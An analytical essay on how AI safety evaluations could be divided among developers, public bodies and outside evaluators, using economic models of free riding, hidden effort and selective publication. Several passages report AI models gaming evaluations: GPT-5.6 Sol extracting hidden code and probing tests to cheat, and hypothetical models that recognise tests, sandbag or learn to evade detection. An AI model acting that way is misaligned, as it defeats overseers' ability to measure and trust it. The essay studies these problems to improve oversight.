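# Dividing safety evaluation among AI developers, and what makes the evaluations good

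## What there is to divide, and why developers leave gaps

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. People use the results to judge how risky the model is. Developers, the companies that train AI models, test their own products. Government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms also do some testing.

Evaluations take money and experts who are hard to find. Much of the work behind a good evaluation would be equally useful to every other developer, so each developer has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it. Someone therefore has to decide who does which part. It also matters whether those doing the work have reason to do it well, and a developer testing its own product has reasons both to test it thoroughly and not to.

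### From a worry to a decision

A common worry is that a chatbot could help someone with no training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. A human uplift study can test this by measuring how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The evaluator might be the developer, a rival, a public body or an outside organisation. It might recruit two hundred novices, set them all the same harmless laboratory exercise, and give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary internet connection.

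An evaluation starts with someone choosing a risk and narrowing it to a question that a test can answer. "Could this model contribute to a biological attack?" is too broad, for example, but it can be narrowed to "Does this model raise the share of novices who finish a given exercise?" Someone then has to build the test, which means finding an exercise close enough to the dangerous work to be informative, writing a scoring guide, and deciding how many participants the study needs.

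Running the test properly includes elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or more computing time. Without it, a low score doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability. If the novices use a version of the model that refuses most biology questions, the study mainly measures the refusals and reveals little about what someone who got around them could do.

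The next step is to interpret the results. Suppose 12 of the 100 novices without the model finish the exercise, and 19 of the 100 with it. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large in groups this small. Even if the difference is real, someone has to decide how much uplift is too much. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that in evaluation generally, the evaluator judges a measurement against a standard such as "safe enough", and that the standard is a value judgment.

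Finally, someone has to act on the result by releasing the model, adding safeguards or holding it back. This step can be missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit's expert panel grades nine developers, faults xAI for having no procedure that links crossing a danger threshold to a release decision.

Different parties can take on different stages of an evaluation. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) separate developing an evaluation from conducting and interpreting it, but warn that the boundaries are not always clear. Interpreting a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. If an authority assigns these two tasks to different parties, it therefore has to make sure that the party building the test documents its work for the party interpreting the results.

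### Shared methods and tests of one model

Some of this work needs to be done only once, while other parts must be repeated for every model. The laboratory exercise, scoring guide and study design in the uplift example are a shared method that any developer can use. Thurnherr and colleagues call an evaluation "model neutral" when its builders don't need access to the specific model it will test.

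The test itself has to be run again for each model. Evaluators learn almost nothing about one developer's chatbot from a study of a rival's, and they may not learn much about the same developer's next version either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to reassess their findings whenever a developer deploys an update. Elicitation mostly has to be repeated for each model too, because working out by hand how to get the best from a model takes repeated attempts on that model. Whoever does it needs about as much access as the person who conducts the final test.

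So "one party builds it and everyone uses it" can be a sensible plan for methods, and can't be a plan for runs.

Shared methods also become less useful over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) studies benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing AI systems. In the paper's model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current systems, and it loses value when it leaks into training data or when developers optimise for it. The paper cites SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which AI systems passed human performance within eighteen months. Replacement questions have to be harder, which requires rarer and more expensive experts. The paper supports this with data from one hiring platform, where the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

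That evidence is about expert piecework in law, medicine, engineering and finance, so it applies to safety evaluations only by analogy. An uplift study probably stays useful longer than a question set, because it measures whether a novice can do a task, which remains relevant for as long as the task is dangerous. But it seems right in general that whoever agrees to supply a shared method takes on the work of maintaining it as well as building it.

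### Why nobody builds the method alone

Suppose a better method for measuring biological uplift costs 30 units to build and is worth 20 to each of four developers once it exists. A developer that builds it alone spends 30 to get 20, so none does. Yet the method is worth 80 to the four together. If they split the cost equally, each pays 7.5 and ends up 12.5 better off.

Each developer would rather leave the work to the others than split it with them. Suppose that the developers who join share the cost equally and publish the method so that all four can use it.

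| Developers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 12.5 | (none) |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | −10 | 20 |

If all four developers pay, any one of them gains by dropping out, since it would get 20 instead of 12.5. A second then gains by dropping out too. Neither of the remaining two gains by leaving, because the other would face the whole bill and give up, and both would get nothing. A voluntary deal can therefore survive with two payers and two free riders. It can also fail to start if all four hold out to be free riders.

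Economists call something like the published method a public good: one user leaves no less of it for the others, and the builder can't easily keep anyone out. Esposito and Zhang put the problem in general form. Let *V*(*B*) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity *B*, let *C*(*I*) be the cost of investing *I* in it, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the value that the producer captures. Society would do best to invest until

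*V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*),

that is, until the value of a little more investment just equals its cost. The producer instead stops where

α · *V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*),

which, under the usual assumptions of diminishing returns and rising costs, happens earlier. In the four-developer example α is 20/80, or one quarter, if one counts only the value to developers.

The formula also implies, as the all-or-nothing example does not, that a developer that does build a method will tend to make it less thorough than all its users together would want. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1 and don't estimate it. The assumption looks safe for anything a developer publishes, though a builder that could charge the other users a fee would capture more of the value and so invest more.

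*Reclaiming the Digital Commons (2023)* makes a parallel argument about training data that improves safety, but adds that whether a developer gains by skimping depends partly on how its customers respond to safety. If customers reward safety strongly enough, developers will close some of the gap without anyone having to organise them.

If the method is instead worth 35 to each developer, and each keeps its own work private, all four build it and spend a total of 120 on something that one of them could have built for 30. Gaps and duplication both arise because nobody coordinates. Which one occurs depends on whether the method is worth its full cost to a single developer.

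The discussion so far leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual market failure, in which companies have too little incentive to invest in preventing harms that fall on third parties, especially harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose the method costs 90, is worth 20 to each of the four developers, and is worth another 200 to the public. Even if the developers cooperated perfectly, they would decline to fund it, because their combined benefit of 80 is less than the cost. Cost-sharing can't fix that case, which takes public money or an obligation.

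### What the gaps look like

There is better evidence for gaps than for duplication. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded nine developers on risk assessment, giving none more than a C+ and failing four. It also noted that xAI had no data on whether its models could automate AI research. Four of the nine companies did not return the institute's survey, so some of the low grades may reflect missing information more than missing tests.

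Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic count, covering a different set of risks, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, for how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of that difference probably arises because the team searched for outside papers on these subjects and kept only the peer-reviewed ones, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it didn't cover. The scores also don't measure whether the evaluations were sound.

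They also found that developers' reporting on environmental costs got worse after 2023, so inability can't be the whole explanation for the gaps. One of the ten people they interviewed at developers said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." We would expect this if developers were free-riding. Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used, or who labelled its data and on what terms.

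Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) reports that policymakers and industry overestimate how many good evaluations of dangerous capabilities exist and underestimate how long new ones take to build. Apollo's business is building evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion but also direct experience of the problem.

There is much less evidence about duplication. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found nine about safety evaluations. They mention duplication as a danger for outside funders who ignore what companies are already doing, but they don't try to measure it. Measuring it would be hard, because companies have commercial and security reasons to leave some of this work unpublished. Some repetition is also useful, because two teams that independently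 reach the same answer give more assurance than one.

### The developer's conflict of interest

Free riding explains why developers do too little. A separate problem is that a developer gains when its own model passes. Thurnherr and colleagues see this conflict of interest in developing, conducting and interpreting evaluations, and consider it most serious when governments rely on the results. A developer can leave out an awkward risk, choose easy tasks, put little effort into elicitation, or decide what counts as "safe enough" after seeing the score. Outsiders often find it difficult to tell how hard the evaluator tried.

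Delaney and colleagues list incentives for developers to test their models, including reputation, legal compliance, and the chance that elicitation will show them how to make a model more useful. A developer may well want accurate results for its own use but flattering ones to publish. Delaney and colleagues worry that companies will prefer to write the tests themselves so that they can shape them. This is sometimes harmless, as when the company knows technical details that outsiders don't, but in other cases it produces a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass.

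Esposito and Zhang add that the incentive to shape a test grows as more depends on the score. This is awkward for regulators, because attaching legal consequences to an evaluation makes it matter but also increases the incentive to distort it.

### The present default

Each developer currently evaluates its own models, with some outside testing. *FLARE-AI (2026)* distinguishes first-party evaluation (in-house), second-party (by a contractor) and third-party (independent). Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, say that developers mostly control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. However, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Written rules also rely mostly on self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions (2026)* finds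 self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions and an independent third party in 30, with some provisions allowing either. Human uplift testing appears twice in the sample. Outside testing capacity is small and uneven. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* says that the specialised auditing organisations are far from mature and are all in the United States and the United Kingdom. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has substantially less.

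Several arrangements could change this. A public or joint industry authority could assign each evaluation to a party with both the skill and the independence to do it. It could impose heavier duties for larger developers or more capable models, as some laws already do. It could also invite bids for paid evaluation work, reward good evaluations, or hold contests in which developers compete to produce them. Developers could run their own evaluations on one another's models, or hand the work to outside evaluators, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

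## Why a poor evaluation can pass for a good one

However an authority divides the work, it ends up reading other people's reports. Every developer hopes the evaluator will report finding nothing dangerous, but both careful and careless evaluators can report that.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that one new model in ten has some dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen. A careful test catches the ability in 80% of the models that have it, and a careless test catches it in 20%. To keep the sums short, suppose that neither test ever raises a false alarm. Then for every 1,000 models:

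| | Careful test | Careless test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 80 | 20 |
| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 80 |
| Clean reports | 920 | 980 |
| Share of clean reports that are wrong | 2.2% | 8.2% |

In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test and *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance of danger after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

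The careless test lowers the estimate only from 10% to 8.2%, but its report reads the same as the careful test's. A reader who thinks the two kinds of evaluator are equally likely would estimate 5.3%, which is too high for the carefully tested model and too low for the carelessly tested one.

An evaluator's track record is weak evidence of how careful it is. The careful evaluator has a 43% chance of finding nothing in ten models, and the careless one has an 82% chance, so ten clean reports in a row raise the odds of carelessness by a factor of less than two. Waiting for missed models to cause harm takes even longer. If one in ten of them causes harm that someone traces back to it, such harm follows 0.2% of the careful evaluator's clean reports and 0.8% of the careless one's. The authority would need hundreds of reports to notice the difference.

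In economics, a "credence good" is something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, such as some car repairs. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, apply the idea to benchmark scores, which consumers use because they can't assess a model's abilities directly. The idea fits safety evaluations at least as well.

In practice, much of the gap between a careful and a careless test comes from elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that when the worry is human misuse, evaluators might be able to show that their elicitation was adequate, for instance if they can fine-tune the model and the public can't. When the worry is a model acting on its own, they see no way to show this currently, because the model may underperform on purpose or respond to methods the evaluators don't know. They base this on reasoning rather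 than measurement, and the 80% and 20% above aren't estimates of real tests either.

Running a lot of tests doesn't guarantee a high catch rate either. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a company that puts a coding assistant through 1,000 tests. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write code with security holes. If a misaligned assistant wrote such code in a random 1% of tasks, a perfect record over 1,000 tests would cut the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and always behaves well in them, a perfect record leaves the chance at 50%, even though the company could truthfully report "1,000 tests, no failures" in both cases.

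Developers can also fit a model to a test that they know in advance. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proves that for any finite set of test questions, a model could exist that answers all of them correctly and gets everything else wrong. Most developers have no reason to build anything so extreme, but milder versions do occur in other industries. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with engines that ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. The paper also cites reports that some Fiat engines switched off their emission controls after 22 minutes, when the German test lasted 20.

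### What happens when the authority pays for results

Suppose the authority pays a bonus for each clean report. The careful evaluator collects it 92% of the time and the careless one 98%, and the careless one also spends less on the work, so the bonus rewards carelessness. A developer creates the same incentive, even without a bonus in the contract, if it rehires its evaluator after a clean report and looks for a new one after a bad report.

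A bonus for finding danger looks better at first, since the careful evaluator earns it 8% of the time and the careless one only 2%. Say that doing the work carefully costs the evaluator *c* more than doing it carelessly. A bonus of *B* makes care worthwhile if

*p*(*d*₁ − *d*₂) · *B* ≥ *c*,

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the catch rates of the careful and careless tests. With the numbers above, *B* has to be about 17 times *c*. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, it has to be about 167 times *c*.

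But a bonus that large also gives evaluators a reason to be dishonest. An evaluator that reports danger in every model collects the bonus every time. It can do this without lying, by setting a low threshold for "dangerous" or choosing an exercise so easy that almost any model would help with it. It will also be tempted to report danger based on a difference as small as the one in the earlier uplift example, which could easily be due to chance.

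Paying for findings makes more sense when someone else can easily check them. If an evaluator claims that a model can break into a certain kind of server, it can provide a record of the attack for another team to repeat. It can't demonstrate the absence of a danger in the same way. Most of the reports in the example find no danger, so the authority still has the problem it started with.

### When the authority can't see effort

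In economics, the principal is the party that pays for work, and the agent is the party that does it. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) asked what contract the two should sign when the principal can't see how hard the agent works. In his model, the agent chooses a level of effort *a*, and the outcome *x* depends on *a* and luck. The principal sees only *x* and pays the agent *s*(*x*).

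If the principal could see the effort, it could pay a steady wage on condition that the agent worked hard. The agent would then bear little or none of the risk from bad luck. Since the principal can't see it, the best it can do is to pay more for outcomes that hard work makes likelier. The best contract satisfies

*G*′(*x* − *s*(*x*)) / *U*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ · *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) / *f*(*x*, *a*).

On the left, *G* and *U* are the values that the principal and the agent place on money. On the right, λ reflects how well the agent has to do overall, and *f*(*x*, *a*) is the probability of outcome *x* given effort *a*. The fraction *f*ₐ/*f* measures how fast that probability changes as effort rises, as a proportion of the probability itself. It is positive for outcomes that suggest hard work and negative for outcomes that suggest slacking, so pay rises and falls with the evidence of effort. Holmstrom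 proves that μ is greater than zero, so the principal would still like more effort than it gets, and the contract is strictly worse than one based on visible effort.

His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. When the principal can see the repairman's effort, the best contract is a flat wage of 1/4, and the repairman's effort is 1. When the principal can't see it, the best contract pays (1/4 + *x*/2)² for a machine that runs for time *x*, but even under this contract the repairman's effort is only 1/2.

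Rewarding an evaluator for effort is harder than rewarding the repairman. In the 1,000-model example, a careful evaluator reports a finding in 8% of its evaluations and a careless one in 2%, so a finding is fairly good evidence of effort. A clean report is little evidence either way, because careful evaluators produce one 92% of the time and careless evaluators 98%. Holmstrom's reasoning therefore puts nearly all of the reward on findings, which even a careful evaluator rarely makes. A small organisation with monthly wages to pay would want a lot of extra money to accept that risk.

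The result assumes that the agent dislikes both effort and risk, and that both sides agree on the odds. The assumption about risk matters because Harris and Raviv (1979) show that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk. The principal can then make the agent bear the consequences of its own work. A safety evaluator would have to pay for the damage from every danger it missed. Few could pay for an epidemic, so I doubt that this alternative to monitoring is available here.

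Another of the model's assumptions fails more badly. The repairman can't fake how long the machine runs, whereas an evaluator writes its own report.

Holmstrom also shows that any extra information about the agent's effort, even if imperfect, can make both sides better off. This is the basic argument for back-checks and for fines based on their results.

### When the authority can count only part of the work

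An authority that can't see effort may pay for something it can count, such as the number of tests. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can be worse than a flat fee. It starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the exam covered.

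Apply this to an evaluator that spends *t* hours running tests and *e* hours on elicitation. The authority pays a fixed fee β plus α for each hour's worth of tests, and it can't measure elicitation at all. In a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the evaluator's gain is

α*t* + β − *C*(*t* + *e*) − ½*r*α²σ²,

where *C* is the cost of its total hours, *r* is its dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the count. Elicitation appears only as a cost. If α is anything above zero, the evaluator does best by spending every hour on tests. With α at zero it has no financial reason to favour either task, so it may as well divide its hours sensibly.

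Few evaluators care only about money. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask result to AI models that are trained against a score, and let the model give some weight to the score and some to the real goal. The same idea works for evaluators. Suppose that the catch rate is 3.2 times the share of hours spent on tests times the share spent on elicitation, so that an even split catches 80%. Give the evaluator a weight of *m* on its pay and 1 − *m* on doing a good evaluation, and let it choose the shares *t* and *e* that maximise

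2*m* log *t* + (1 − *m*)(log *t* + log *e*).

It then spends (1 + *m*)/2 of its time on tests and (1 − *m*)/2 on elicitation, and its catch rate is 0.8(1 − *m*²).

| Weight on pay (*m*) | Time on tests | Time on elicitation | Catch rate | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 15% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

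The formula for the catch rate is invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it. As the evaluation gets worse, the number of tests in the report nearly doubles, so an authority that counts tests would rate the worst evaluation highest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are to weaken the incentive on the measurable task, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An authority might pay one team a flat fee for elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model, and pay another team per test to run the result through a fixed set of exercises. This only works if the two tasks can be done separately, which is hard because elicitation often involves looking at failed tests and trying again.

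The main assumption is that an hour spent on one task makes an hour on the other more burdensome. If running tests taught the evaluator a lot about elicitation, paying for tests could improve both the testing and the elicitation. A flat fee works only if the evaluator will do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay, out of professional pride or concern for its reputation. If the authority awards the flat fee to the lowest bidder, it may well select the evaluator that plans to do the least.

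### When several parties share the reward

Many evaluations are joint work. The developer provides access and knows the model's quirks, an outside organisation builds the tests, and biologists or security experts score the answers. As Social Science Space notes, Holmstrom extended his 1979 analysis to joint work in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He showed that if a team divides all its earnings among its members, no way of dividing them will get full effort from everyone.

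Suppose four contributors put in efforts *a*₁ to *a*₄, the evaluation is worth the sum of these efforts, and an effort of *a* costs the contributor *a*²/2. The team does best when each puts in 1. The evaluation is then worth 4, the effort costs 2 in total, and the team is 2 better off. But if they split the reward equally, each keeps only a quarter of what it adds, so it stops at an effort of 1/4. The evaluation is then worth 1, and the team is only 7/8 better off.

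Unequal shares don't solve this. A contributor puts in full effort only if it keeps all of each extra unit of value it creates. If *s*ᵢ(*x*) is contributor *i*'s share when the evaluation is worth *x*, full effort from everyone requires *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1 for all four contributors, so the slopes would have to add up to 4. But they add up to 1, because the four shares add up to *x*.

An outsider can fix this by promising each of the four contributors 1 if the evaluation is worth at least 4, and nothing otherwise. If three do their part, the fourth can spend 1/2 on effort and receive 1, or do less and receive nothing, so it does its part too. The outsider must really be willing to keep the money if the evaluation falls short. Without an outsider, contributors whose evaluation was worth 3.9 would rather share the 3.9 than throw it away.

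This has problems even in theory. If three members of the team do nothing, the fourth won't do all the work alone, so it is also stable for nobody to work. The outsider also profits when the team narrowly fails, which gives it a reason to hope for failure or even cause it. An authority could avoid this incentive by withholding something it doesn't gain from keeping, such as permission to release the model.

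The simple version assumes that luck plays no part, that the contributors don't mind risk, and that the outsider can see what the evaluation is worth. An authority can't see what the evaluation is worth, so if it releases the reward whenever the report is clean, it gives the whole team a reason to be careless. Withholding the reward from everyone is useful only once the authority has some measure of the evaluation's quality.

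### One model, three scores

Evaluators also make choices after the tests are over, and these can matter more than the tests. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated a lot. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

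| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR had few long tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

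METR published all three numbers and said none was a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. An evaluator with less integrity could have published only the number that suited its client, and the report would have looked more decisive. One that never checked for cheating would have published the highest number without knowing there was a choice. Checking a model's work for cheating is an example of hidden effort, because readers can't tell from the score whether anyone did it.

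METR also raised a version of the clean-report problem. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think an ordinary pre-release evaluation can settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

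### Publishing only the best result

A developer can get a flattering result from careful tests by running many of them and choosing which to publish. The best-documented case in AI concerns popularity, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested 10 privately during the period studied. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on Chatbot Arena.

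Choosing the best of several noisy scores pushes the published score up even if all the variants are equally good. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a single score comes out at *x* or below, then the probability that all *N* scores do is *F*(*x*)^*N*. The average best score exceeds the average single score by

∫ (*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)^*N*) d*x*,

which is above zero whenever *N* is at least 2 and there is any luck in the scores.

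How large the bias is depends on *N* and on the amount of luck. When the noise follows a bell curve, people often estimate it as √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations. That formula gives an upper limit, and it is noticeably too high for realistic numbers of tries:

| Number of tries | √(2 ln *N*) | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.57 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.25 |

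The best of 27 tries scores about 2 standard deviations too high, compared with the formula's estimate of 2.6. An experiment by Singh and colleagues can be used to convert this to points. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high.

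Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer can benefit from ordinary noise alone by picking the best score. Arena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give larger but inconsistent figures from simulations: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena says the size of the effect in the original plot came from an arbitrary choice of variance. The part due to luck was probably closer to 10 or 20 points than to 100.

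Meta's variants presumably weren't identical, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. Users do benefit if a variant wins because it is better and the developer releases it. Only the part of the score that comes from luck is misleading, and it shrinks as new votes come in after the release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 still lets developers test several variants, but marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes.

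Someone has to pay for each repeat of a safety evaluation, and developers are also tempted to publish the result that makes a model look least dangerous. Suppose a developer commissions three evaluations like the careful test described earlier, which catches 80% of dangerous models, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. A dangerous model then has a 49% chance of producing at least one clean report, and the chance that a model with a published clean report is dangerous rises from 2.2% to 5.1%. With ten evaluations it rises to 9.0%, which is worse than with a single careless test.

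Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently. If the developer in the example had to publish all three of its evaluations, three clean reports would leave less than a 0.1% chance of danger. That figure assumes the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Evaluators who use the same methods will tend to miss the same things, so the real benefit would be smaller.

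## Matching each evaluation to a party able and independent enough to do it

An authority could assign each evaluation to a party that can do it well and has no incentive to do otherwise. Often no single party meets both conditions, because the people who know a model best work for the company that sells it.

Thurnherr and colleagues, in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, give the most complete published method for choosing who should build an evaluation. A different party may later run it.

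### Four ways to get an evaluation built

A public body, such as a government's AI safety institute, can build the evaluation itself. It can use classified information, keep the work secret and stay independent of developers. But this takes a lot of public money and doesn't help other organisations learn to build evaluations.

The public body can also build the evaluation jointly with contractors. This brings in specialists and lets the public body follow the work closely. It is still expensive, and coordinating the two sides adds to the cost.

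Alternatively, a public body, a foundation or a developer can give grants to outside organisations that work independently. Several grantees can try different approaches to the same risk and repeat one another's work. But the funder sees less of how they build their evaluations, so it may not notice a bad one.

Finally, developers can build evaluations themselves, voluntarily or because a law requires it. They have the expertise and access to the models, and Thurnherr and colleagues consider this route cost-effective. Its main weakness is the developer's conflict of interest.

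### The criteria and the sort

The memo's abstract announces nine criteria for choosing among these routes, but the text lists eight:

| Group | Criterion | What the authority asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Subject skills | How rare is the necessary knowledge, for example of virology? |
| Risk | Secrecy | Does the work require classified information? |
| Risk | Urgency | Could harm come soon, with no adequate test available yet? |
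| Risk | Incentives | How important is it to prevent the harm, and does the builder share that aim? |
| Method | Model access | Does the builder need more access than the public has? |
| Method | Cost | Who can afford the data, experts and computing time? |
| Method | Technical skills | Who knows how to prompt the model or study its inner workings? |
| Method | Verifiability | Could a public body tell whether someone else's evaluation works? |

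The memo's worked examples also use two factors that aren't on the list, how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the testing is. The memo adapts its framework from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which includes risk uncertainty, so that may be the missing ninth factor.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. The authority first identifies who can build the evaluation, which rules out parties without the necessary skills, security clearance, access or money. It then asks which of the remaining parties would produce an effective evaluation fastest or most efficiently, and which are independent enough given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a capable party's interests differ from the public's, the authority also asks whether a public body would notice if the evaluation didn't work, and how long that would take.

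An independent organisation without the skills is therefore ruled out before its independence is considered. But the memo notes that public and private bodies can both build expertise if they have enough resources. It doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria when they conflict, as they would if the developer could build an urgent test fastest.

### Three worked examples

Suppose the authority wants to know whether a model can give detailed instructions for making advanced biological weapons. The evaluators would attack the model's safeguards with nearly full access to its inner workings, and try hard to draw out its abilities. Building this test could require classified information. Some people in private companies have security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale classified work is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material.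 That rules out developers for much of the work, and most outside organisations also lack access to classified information. That leaves government weapons experts, who also do well on independence, so the memo assigns this evaluation to public bodies. The developer would still need to give them access to the model, which a law could require.

A human uplift study like the one described earlier measures how much a model helps with public information. The builders need biologists, but not secrets or deep access to the model. According to the memo, the study should be fairly cheap to develop. Running it could be expensive, because someone has to recruit new participants for each model.

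Many parties could build such a study, so the authority can demand more independence. It also needs several different studies, because a model could help with biological weapons in many ways and nobody knows which matter most. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies fund several outside organisations, and potentially require developers to build some verifiable evaluations too. Involving developers brings in more of the few people who currently know how to build biosecurity evaluations.

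The answer can change with the developer's plans. If the developer intends to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), the people building the evaluation need to be able to fine-tune the model, because anyone could fine-tune it for harmful purposes once the weights are published. The memo adds that weights might leak, so it may be wise to test some models as if the developer were going to publish their weights.

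The last example tests whether a model would help with cyberattacks, using only prompts and the model's answers. Cybersecurity experts work inside and outside government, and most of the information isn't classified. The memo's recommendation is the same as for the uplift study.

Only the first of the three examples goes entirely to government, because it may need classified information and certainly needs deep access to the model. Severity can't explain the difference, since all three involve severe harm.

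### How other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues reach a similar division by comparing nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They found that the government's direct role varies widely. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

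They use these cases to derive a three-step procedure for choosing an auditor. The authority first asks how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if it involves severe potential harm to outsiders, poorly understood risks, sensitive information, or claims that are expensive to check. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. The authority then considers efficiency by asking who has, or could build up, the staff, skills and access. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits to do and little of the information is sensitive. Finally, the authority picks the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

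For AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and look at least partly inside the model. They would leave simpler tests, such as benchmarks, and most audits of a developer's management and security to private auditors under public oversight.

This is compatible with the Thurnherr memo, because the two frameworks mostly cover different stages. Stein and colleagues expect that every type of party might help develop audits, but they want only public bodies to collect and judge the evidence in critical audits. An outside organisation could therefore design a test that only a government runs.

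Their comparison doesn't show which industry AI should copy, because the scores for AI vary so widely. They rated each industry on up to seven factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and averaged the ratings. Cybersecurity in nuclear power scored 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while radio devices and accounting both scored 1.43. Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could rank below power grid cybersecurity or above nuclear cybersecurity. Their recommendation to involve public bodies depends on AI belonging near the top of that range.

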